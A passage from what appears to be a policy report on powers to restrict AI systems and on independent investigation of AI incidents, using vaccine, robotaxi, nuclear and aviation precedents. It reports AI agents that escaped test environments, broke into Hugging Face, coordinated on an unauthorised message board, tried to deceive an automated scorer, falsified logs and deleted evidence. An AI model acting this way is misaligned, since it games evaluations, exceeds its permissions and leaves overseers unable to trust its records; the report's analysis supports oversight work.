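In the invented chatbot case, three users reportedly attempted suicide. The case is Red if the update contributed to the attempts, but in the first week nobody knows whether it did. The NRC issues a preliminary colour while it finishes its assessment, and an AI regulator could do the same. It would use the preliminary colour to set the depth of the review and any interim measure, and decide on lasting remedies after issuing the final colour.

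### The ten-day pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

A well-known recent example of restricting a product on preliminary evidence comes from medicine. On 13 April 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. More than 6.8 million people in the United States had received it. The agencies had reports that six of them had then developed a rare blood clot in the brain along with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. All six were women aged 18 to 48, and one had died.

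That was less than one case per million doses, but the agencies had good reasons to take it seriously. The combination of symptoms was very unusual, and European regulators had just linked it to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. Doctors also needed to know quickly, because heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make the condition worse. The pause was only a recommendation, but states and pharmacies followed it almost at once.

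Publicity about the pause led doctors to look for more cases. By 23 April the CDC had confirmed 15 cases among about 8 million doses, all in women, three of whom had died. The rate was about 7 per million doses in women under 50 and about 0.9 per million in older women. The CDC's vaccine advisers had met on 14 April and decided they needed more data. They met again on 23 April and voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccination for all adults. The agencies lifted the pause that evening and added a warning about the clots.

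Further cases supported the original suspicion, and in December 2021 the CDC recommended the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's. In May 2022, after 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another.

The evidence on public trust is mixed. In polls by *The Economist* and YouGov, the share of Americans who considered this vaccine safe fell from 52 to 37 percent within days. When the health research group KFF polled people later that month, fewer than half were confident that it was safe, compared with about 70 percent for each of the other two vaccines. But KFF found no drop in the share of adults who had been vaccinated or wanted a vaccine as soon as possible. The loss of trust therefore seems to have been mostly limited to this vaccine.

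Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked around the time of the pause and then declined. Some commentators blamed the agencies, but the pause's effect is hard to isolate because supply was already overtaking demand in many places and fewer than 5 percent of the doses given had been Johnson & Johnson's. The polls also can't show how much trust the agencies would have lost if they had said nothing and a newspaper had found the deaths first.

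Several conditions limited the disruption from this pause. Americans had two other vaccines to choose from. The agencies knew roughly how many doses clinics had given, so they could calculate the rate of harm. An expert committee was ready to meet the next day, which kept the pause short. A regulator that wants to limit a pause of an AI system to ten days would need to arrange access to usage figures and experts in advance.

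### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The California regulator that later suspended Cruise did not learn about the dragging for more than a week.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already taken a smaller step against Cruise in August. After a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed.

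When Cruise met the DMV the day after the October crash, more than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging. The department says the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that nobody mentioned the dragging. It learned about it later from another agency and did not get the full video until 13 October. Cruise at first insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm it hired concluded that staff had tried to play all of it but had a bad internet connection, and that they had not explained what the missing part showed.

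On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver, mainly because the cars were not safe for public use and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test cars with a human ready to take over, so even this measure was partial. Two days later the company stopped driverless operations nationwide. Cruise never fully recovered, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

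The dragging, which Cruise withheld, showed a fault that the crash alone did not. A careful human driver might also have hit someone thrown in front of the car, but would probably not have driven off with her underneath. The omission also meant that the DMV could no longer rely on Cruise's account of anything else. If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, the department might have acted three weeks earlier, perhaps with a narrower order.

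The NRC fared worse at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In the autumn of 2001, its staff drafted an order to shut the plant early for an inspection, because similar reactors had developed cracks. The operator argued that continuing was safe, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown had been a large factor in the decision. The operator later paid $28 million over false statements its employees had made to the NRC about earlier inspections.

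If a regulator can punish a company based on the company's own reports, the company has a reason to hide things. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely try to combine learning with accountability, partly because the prospect of a fine deters people from volunteering information. A regulator could counter this by penalising concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. It could also set a default like OpenAI's internal 30-minute rule. If a developer doesn't hand over the logs by a deadline, an interim restriction begins and lasts until it does. Without this default, an AI company can delay a restriction by answering slowly.

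### Who can restrict an AI model now

In the European Union, the rules for intervention depend on whether the regulator wants to restrict an AI system, such as a hiring tool, or the general-purpose model it is built on.

Under Article 79 of the AI Act, if a national market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority gives the operator at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits.

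The authority looks for a breach first and restricts the system afterwards, which is the reverse of the order in the vaccine pause. It also needs a rule that the system has broken. Because the requirements for high-risk systems have been postponed, an authority can use Article 79 mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of transparency rules. General EU product law, however, lets authorities act faster against serious risks.

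Under Article 93, the Commission can, "where necessary and appropriate", ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make any resulting commitments binding. It has to evaluate the model before it asks for measures against a systemic risk, and it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model for that evaluation.

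Data protection law can be faster than either article. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age question. But this power covers only harm from unlawful handling of personal data, so it would have been little help if ChatGPT had handled the data lawfully but encouraged users to hurt themselves.

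The United Kingdom has no general power of this kind. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's rules for AI safety, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The government's AI Security Institute is respected for testing models, but it is not a regulator. It depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which the committee notes doesn't guarantee action when a company and the institute disagree about safety. If the institute concluded that a widely used chatbot was dangerous, it could tell the developer and the government but could not order the chatbot's withdrawal.

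British regulators can act within their own fields, as Ofcom has tried to do with Grok. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates them. In October, senior officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to the chair of the Commons committee in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

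### Three proposals in the US Congress

The United States has no federal law that sets out when the government may halt a frontier model, although the Trump administration has been approving releases informally. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for such a law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

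| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | A licence, with approval before release | Binding standards for internal and public use |
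| Party support | Democratic | Democratic | Both parties |

MONITOR's licence applies at release, so it is of limited use against a fault that appears six months later unless the regulator can reopen the approval. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would address released models more directly by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after it became law. Short of a halt, the government could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or require a certain level of human oversight. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim calls "a very, very long wait". Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would have few of the lesser powers or the standards needed to judge when a halt was justified.

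FRONTIER has changed since its sponsors introduced it in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the original version included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, but took precedence over new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Republican Jay Obernolte, who co-led that version, has not formally joined the revised one.

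Who does the testing may matter more than how the power to block is worded. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that a requirement for government assessment is only as strong as the assessor's capacity. The likely assessor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, which would need enough staff to keep up with every frontier release. Because there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. That argument favours the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators, who would also be better placed than a visiting auditor to advise on an emergency order because they would already know the model and the company's records.

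### Weighing a mistaken pause against delay

A restriction is worthwhile, roughly, if p × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that the suspected fault is real, H is the daily harm the restriction would prevent if the fault is real, and C is the daily burden of the restriction on users and the company. If p is 20 percent, H must be more than five times C. Regulators can seldom measure H and C in the same units, but the formula shows that narrow measures are valuable because they reduce C and so can be worthwhile even when p is low.

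Suppose that long conversations make up 2 percent of the invented chatbot's use but 60 percent of the suspected harm. Users would lose about a fiftieth as much from a cap on conversation length as from a withdrawal of the chatbot, and the cap would still prevent more than half of the harm. If a regulator needed to be 60 percent sure of the fault to justify a withdrawal, it would need to be only 2 percent sure to justify the cap. The strongest argument for graded powers is that they let a regulator act within days on evidence that would never support a ban.

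The calculation treats all use as equally valuable, which may be wrong. Some people who talk to a chatbot for hours are lonely or in crisis and depend on it, so a sudden cap could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Such attachments can be strong. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so loudly that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. A regulator could require advance notice, a gradual change or a referral to human help, unless the danger is too urgent.

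Dependence at work is easier to measure. After Italy's order against ChatGPT, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that Italian software developers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They also found that more Italians used tools to get around the block. In a later version of their study, the effect varied with the developers' experience. Both versions suggest that a short block of one chatbot is disruptive but bearable when users have alternatives. A block could be far worse for a hospital that has built its own software on a single model. Some users will also switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

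The harm from delay is harder to see. If the FDA and CDC had waited ten days, doctors might have given heparin to more patients with the new condition, and few of the families would have known why the treatment mattered. Nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse, so the NRC's decision to wait could have looked like good judgement if the hole had gone unnoticed for another year. Because a missed case can leave little trace, a regulator should record its reasons when it decides not to restrict a system, just as a company should when it decides not to escalate.

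Restrictions are weakest against open-weight models. The EU's Article 93 lets the Commission ask for a model's "recall", but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. A regulator can order websites to stop offering the model and tell companies that run it for customers to add safeguards or switch it off. That would protect most ordinary users, who rely on hosted copies, but not the victims of someone who runs the model privately. The developer may also be out of reach, since most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, according to the Commons committee.

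The committee rightly lists weak safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. A regulator can tolerate some uncertainty when a hosted model is released because it can intervene later. With open weights, it has to do most of the review beforehand, or ask the developer to host the model for a few months first and publish the weights only if no serious fault appears.

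## Independent investigation of serious incidents

A regulator that restricts a system usually has to act before anyone knows exactly what went wrong. In American transport, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates the cause. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers, grounded 171 similar aircraft. They began returning to service about three weeks later. The NTSB took almost 18 months to finish its investigation. It found that Boeing had not adequately trained, guided and supervised its factory workers, and that ineffective oversight by the FAA had contributed to the accident.

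The FAA might not have reached that last conclusion if it had investigated, because regulators and manufacturers both have a stake in the answer. After the AI breakouts of 2026, the developers did most of the investigating themselves.

### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB automatically opens a case after an aircraft accident. The rules define an accident as an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, between the time people board for a flight and the time they leave. The Portland flight qualified on damage alone. Operators must also notify the NTSB immediately of certain other events, such as an in-flight fire or a failure of the flight controls, even if everyone is unharmed. The board handles more than a thousand aviation accidents a year. Most involve small private aircraft and get a much shorter investigation than an airliner accident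 would.

Investigators can enter the site, test the wreckage and copy records. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The operator has to preserve the wreckage, recordings and relevant records until investigators take custody of them.

The Portland case also shows that these powers cannot recover evidence that has been erased or was never created. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and it had recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. Boeing could find no record of the work in which its staff had removed the panel, and a subpoena could not have produced a document that nobody had written. A subpoena would have helped with the names of the 25 people on the team responsible for doors. Two months after the accident, the NTSB's chair told the Senate that Boeing still had not provided them, and the company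 did so soon afterwards.

The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of an accident and makes recommendations. It cannot fine a company or ground an aircraft, and under its regulations it does not investigate to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". If the evidence points to a deliberate crime, the FBI can lead the investigation.

By law, nobody may use any part of the board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The NTSB's regulations interpret this ban as covering the board's analysis and its determination of probable cause, but not the factual reports that its investigators write. Passengers who sued over the Portland accident could therefore use the finding that bolts were missing, but not the board's opinion about why they were missing.

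Air accident investigators usually publish a preliminary report within about a month and a final one after a year or two, but they can issue urgent recommendations at any time. About six weeks after the January 2025 collision near Reagan airport, the NTSB recommended closing a nearby helicopter route in some circumstances, while it was still investigating.

### Manufacturers as parties

The NTSB invites organisations whose staff or products were involved in an accident to join the investigation as "parties", because someone who knows aircraft in general may not know a particular part, such as the door panel of a 737 Max 9. In the Portland case, the parties included Boeing, Alaska Airlines and unions, along with the FAA, which has a right to take part. Parties must send technical staff, not lawyers or insurers, and an NTSB investigator leads each working group. The parties help collect facts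 and may propose findings, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board members decide the cause. People who represent victims in compensation claims cannot take part.

In the late 1990s, the NTSB asked RAND, a research institute, to review how it worked. RAND's study, *Safety in the Skies*, criticised the party system because the companies most likely to help with an investigation are also the ones victims are most likely to sue. Even an honest engineer from such a company may find it easier to imagine faults in another company's part. RAND also found that the NTSB's staff were overstretched, which made it harder for them to do without the companies' help. The study recommended keeping the system but adding independent experts, such as those from universities and government laboratories.

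The NTSB can punish parties that break its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system because Tesla had published information about the crash without approval. In June 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information and barred the company from questioning witnesses at a public hearing, after Boeing gave journalists unpublished details of the Portland investigation.

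An investigation of an AI incident would need the developer's help even more, since few people outside the company know how it trained a model or built a test. RAND's remedy would also be harder to apply, because many of the best-qualified outsiders work for a competitor, used to work for the developer, or depend on it for access to models.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a similar body for computer systems. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2022. It could have up to 20 members, who all had other jobs, either as senior officials at agencies such as the FBI and the NSA or as experts at companies such as Google and Palo Alto Networks.

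The Cyber Safety Review Board had no subpoena power, and officials largely chose what it reviewed. Biden's order had named the SolarWinds hack, a Russian espionage campaign, as the board's first subject, but the board instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot skip an airliner crash in this way.

Its best-known report, the third, was published in 2024 and examined a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also found a problem with the explanation Microsoft had published in September 2023 of how the hackers probably got the key. Microsoft later told the board that it had no evidence for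 part of this explanation, but it corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

The board's review is good evidence that outside investigation is useful, even without compulsory powers. But Microsoft chose to cooperate, and even then the board could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key. Some board members also worked for Microsoft's competitors, which gave a company that disliked the findings an easy reason to dismiss them.

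In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The government does not appear to have revived the board since. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that members of both parties in Congress want a new board that would also cover AI.

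The administration could end the old board's work with a memo because Congress had never written the board into law. The NTSB is established by law, which protects it, but not completely. President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, though the agency kept investigating.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made an early case for an AI equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Dixon and Frase compared incident reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Transport had investigation boards that found root causes and turned them into safety measures. Dixon and Frase recommended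 an independent agency to do the same for AI, and suggested collecting technical data automatically, as a flight recorder does.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, responds to the summer's breakouts. It points out that the public learned of them only through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had broken into, and the developers. EU reporting rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another. The brief recommends requiring both, and extending reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

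A week later, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a board much like the NTSB, with five members who serve five-year terms, no more than three from one party. It would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts.

Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, has designed a process for investigating harm from AI products in Utah. The state exempts some AI companies from certain rules while it tests their products under supervision. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* explains that the state office running the exemption programme would bring together officials, developers and industry experts to find out why a product caused harm.

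| Proposal | What opens an investigation | Who investigates | Powers and duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Frase | A significant AI incident | A new independent agency | Finds root causes and recommends safety measures |
| GovAI | A sufficiently serious incident or near miss | An independent investigator; the recommendations name no agency | Developers must preserve specified data, make agents easier to trace and plan how to fix failures |
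| Markey bill | A hack by AI agents that affects federal systems or critical infrastructure; also near misses | A board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms | Can subpoena witnesses; assigns no legal fault |
| Utah framework | Direct harm from a generative AI product in the state's programme | The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Companies pledge to publish the findings |

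None of these triggers is as clear as the NTSB's definition of an accident. "Significant" and "sufficiently serious" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies them, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's history suggests that officials will sometimes avoid an awkward case. The Markey bill is more specific, but Hugging Face is not a federal system, so its breach would qualify only if the board counted the company as critical infrastructure. A better rule would make some investigations automatic, for example whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems and the operator cannot show within a few days how it happened. The board could then choose which near misses to investigate.

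Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treat the choice between a regulatory and a non-regulatory host as an important part of the design. Utah's office would have to investigate products that it had itself exempted from rules, which is the conflict the NTSB exists to avoid. The Markey board would coordinate with the commerce secretary, although the bill keeps the board's reviews separate from enforcement. If Congress also puts a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, as the three frontier AI proposals would, the board may have to criticise that regulator. The board should therefore have its own budget and the right to publish without the secretary's approval.

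The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, similarly urged the British government to set up AI incident reporting, with a coordinated response to major incidents followed by investigations of their root causes.

For now, American legislators can investigate incidents themselves. Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee inquiry into the Hugging Face breach and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported in December that House Democrats also plan to investigate AI companies, while Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws. Congress can issue subpoenas and get executives to testify in public, but it has few people who could analyse a thousand agent logs, and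 its attention depends on the political calendar.

### The inquiries into the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI investigated the breach itself, with outside advisers and under the oversight of its board's Safety and Security Committee. In late July its president, Greg Brockman, declined to answer journalists' questions because the investigation was unfinished, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI published the findings on 26 August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, after the security company CrowdStrike had helped validate the main ones.

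On the same day, three outside researchers published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and produced most of what the public knows about why the agents acted as they did. They found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge them, so that they could deceive it.

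The inquiry also found that impossible tasks probably contributed to the incident. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in which an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be broken into by the permitted method. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Any company that uses this test, or another with many impossible tasks, could fix this problem.

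The terms were very different from those of an NTSB investigation.

| | METR and Redwood inquiry | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI, which set the dates covered | The NTSB decides |
| Time on site | Six days; the original plan was for two | As long as necessary |
| Evidence | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply | The NTSB can take custody of evidence and issue subpoenas |
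| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information, apart from the scope and terms | The NTSB decides, subject to legal protection for trade secrets and some recordings |

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They say OpenAI was forthcoming and, except where they note otherwise, made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not face this pressure, because their access would not depend on an invitation.

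Many of the most important questions were out of scope:

- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern;
- how it arose in training, and how OpenAI could correct it;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the intrusion went;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

The investigation also did not cover all the relevant dates. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that they continued to compromise the company's own systems after the investigation period ended on 13 July. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Nobody independent has therefore publicly confirmed the company's account of its safeguards and repairs, where it has the strongest interest in a favourable answer.

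Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong disagreed about how useful the investigation was. One argued that OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent investigation without real scrutiny, and wanted laws to give investigators NTSB-level access once an incident passes a set severity. Others were glad to have an account besides the company's own. Both views are reasonable, because the inquiry uncovered a lot in six days but its terms excluded the questions a regulator would most need answered.

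### The evidence an investigator needs

An AI agent might delete a customer's files because its training rewarded finishing quickly, because a document it read contained hidden instructions, or because it misunderstood a request to tidy up. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* calls these system-related, contextual and cognitive factors, respectively. To tell them apart, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used.

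Investigators need logs, but the Hugging Face inquiry shows how unreliable they can be. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. By then, agents had gained enough control of the system to delete messages. Developers should therefore store logs where agents cannot write to them, and copy them as soon as an alert goes off.

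It is hard to check whether the records are complete when the developer selects them. On their first two visits, the outside researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. They then took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the relevant activity. Any investigator could use this test, and it works best when the messages and the transcripts come from separate systems.

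The investigators also had too much evidence to read themselves. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. At a million tokens each, a low estimate, a person reading at normal speed would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 working years for all of them. The investigators had to rely on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately deceived them. A permanent board should use models from several developers and have people check a random sample of the models' conclusions.

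An investigator also has to establish whose agent did what. This attribution has at least two levels. A victim, such as the Philadelphia police after the false tip, needs to know which company operated the agent, and the investigator needs to match each action to a particular model and run. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution. Operators could, for example, give every run a unique identifier and record it with each outgoing request. Investigators also need the exact time of each action. OpenAI's transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the outside team had to reconstruct the times.

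An investigator with access to the model can test explanations by giving it the same task thousands of times and changing one thing at a time, such as removing the impossible tasks. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, 3,000 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. This could be a large advantage over aviation, where a crash happens only once. The Hugging Face investigators did not have this access, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. That was a sensible interim measure for a model that had just led a large hacking campaign. But OpenAI said it had not deleted the model, so an investigator with legal powers could perhaps have required tests in an isolated facility.

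To repeat the conditions of an incident, the developer must also keep the model's standing instructions, filters, tools and permissions as they were at the time. For a chatbot, it would need the users' conversations, which are often very private. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case temporarily required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and OpenAI objected that this undermined users' privacy. A preservation rule should therefore cover everything about the model but only conversations relevant to the incident, and set a date for deleting them.

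Investigators need to interview staff because records rarely show why someone approved a risky test or ignored an alert. Wijk and colleagues asked to meet the people investigating the incident and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. An NTSB-style board could also question the people who designed the test and those who decided which safeguards to turn on. Britain's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates failures in medical care, can compel people to give evidence. The law generally bars it from disclosing what they say, and others normally need a High Court order to obtain that evidence. Similar protection might persuade engineers to admit mistakes without having a company lawyer edit their answers.

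### Safe harbours and the claims of victims

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company or person from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions, such as reporting an incident promptly. GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. However, this protection could disadvantage the people the incident harmed.

Under aviation's best-known safe harbour, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's reporting system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension by the FAA. The waiver does not apply to accidents or crimes, so it mainly protects people whose violations harmed no one.

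In healthcare, a 2005 US law protects the analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, which collect and study medical errors, but not the patient's original medical records. A hospital can therefore discuss a mistake frankly without having to give that discussion to a patient's lawyer, and the patient can still use the records as evidence of what happened.

The same distinction would work for AI. In the invented chatbot case, suppose a user died after the update and the family sued. The family would need the conversation, the model version and the date the company learned of the problem. If reporting the incident made all of this confidential, a company could weaken the family's case by filing a report. If only the investigators' conclusions were inadmissible, as with the NTSB, the family could still prove its case with the underlying facts, though it might have to pay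 experts to repeat part of the analysis.

Victims of a serious incident may want records of what happened as well as money. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for records of what the agents had done inside Hugging Face's systems and for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*). A company needs to know where an intruder went to repair its systems properly, so no safe harbour should let a developer withhold those records from the victim.

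A narrow safe harbour that only waives fines may not change companies' behaviour. Victims would lose nothing, because the fines would have gone to the state. But the fines in the state laws are trivial for a large developer, so waiving them would give it little reason to be more candid. Developers have more to fear from lawsuits and bad publicity, and protecting them from lawsuits would make it harder for victims to get compensation.

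For incidents that hurt people, governments should rely mainly on mandatory reports and heavy penalties for concealment. Generous safe harbours for companies that report make more sense for near misses, because no victim loses a legal claim and investigators would otherwise not hear about the incident. A company should still lose this protection if it delayed the report, falsified records or knowingly repeated the same failure.

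### Whether AI failures have enough in common

An accident board is useful only if one investigation helps prevent other accidents. Investigating airliner accidents does this well because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for decades. A developer may replace an AI model within months, so a report that takes 18 months could describe a system no longer in use. AI incidents also vary more than airliner accidents. Investigating a chatbot that encouraged a delusion would require different experts and evidence than investigating an agent that broke into a company.

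AI also has no equivalent yet of metal fatigue, a physical process that engineers can measure and design against. An investigator may show that a model cheats more often when its task is impossible but be unable to explain what in the model causes this. Aviation did not start with a complete theory either, and part of an accident board's job is to discover which failures have a common cause. In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months. British investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until it cracked. Other manufacturers used the findings about fatigue in pressurised cabins.

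The incidents of 2026 already show some repetition. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all got out of test environments within a few months. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Several likely causes do not depend on the details of one model. These include impossible tasks, test environments with a route to the internet, and monitoring that nobody acts on in time. Lessons about them could still be useful after the model is no longer in use.

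The NTSB has also investigated AI directly. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's logs showed that it detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly changed its classification of her. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB gave the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and said that Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight had contributed. The classification fault was specific to Uber's software, but any company that relies on a person to supervise an automated system can learn from the other findings.

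This evidence supports starting with control incidents, which have an identifiable beginning, involve few developers and seem to have recurring causes. An accident board is poorly suited to an ongoing problem such as emotional dependence on chatbots, where the main question is whether the rate has changed. Statisticians and clinicians would be better able to answer that than crash investigators. For control incidents, the board should publish preliminary facts within about a month, so that other developers can check their own systems while they are still running similar models.

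## Expert panels and embedded assessors

An accident board has to learn about a company and its systems after each incident. Some industries also keep a group of experts ready beforehand. The CDC's vaccine advisers, for example, could meet the day after the Johnson & Johnson pause began because the committee already existed. The table describes four other standing bodies, one of which deals with AI.

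| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | What brings a case to it | Does its decision bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data monitoring board of a clinical trial | Usually the trial's sponsor | Results for each treatment group, which the sponsor can't see | Scheduled reviews | No, though sponsors usually accept its advice |
| Safety committee of the European Medicines Agency | National governments and the European Commission | Reports of side effects, plus data that companies must supply | A signal in the data, or a request from a government or the Commission | No, but it can lead to a binding decision |
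| EU scientific panel on AI | The Commission | Its own research, plus data that the Commission obtains for it | The panel's own suspicion | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first chairs, who helped choose the other members | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Appeals from users and referrals from Meta | Yes for individual posts, no for general policy |

### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

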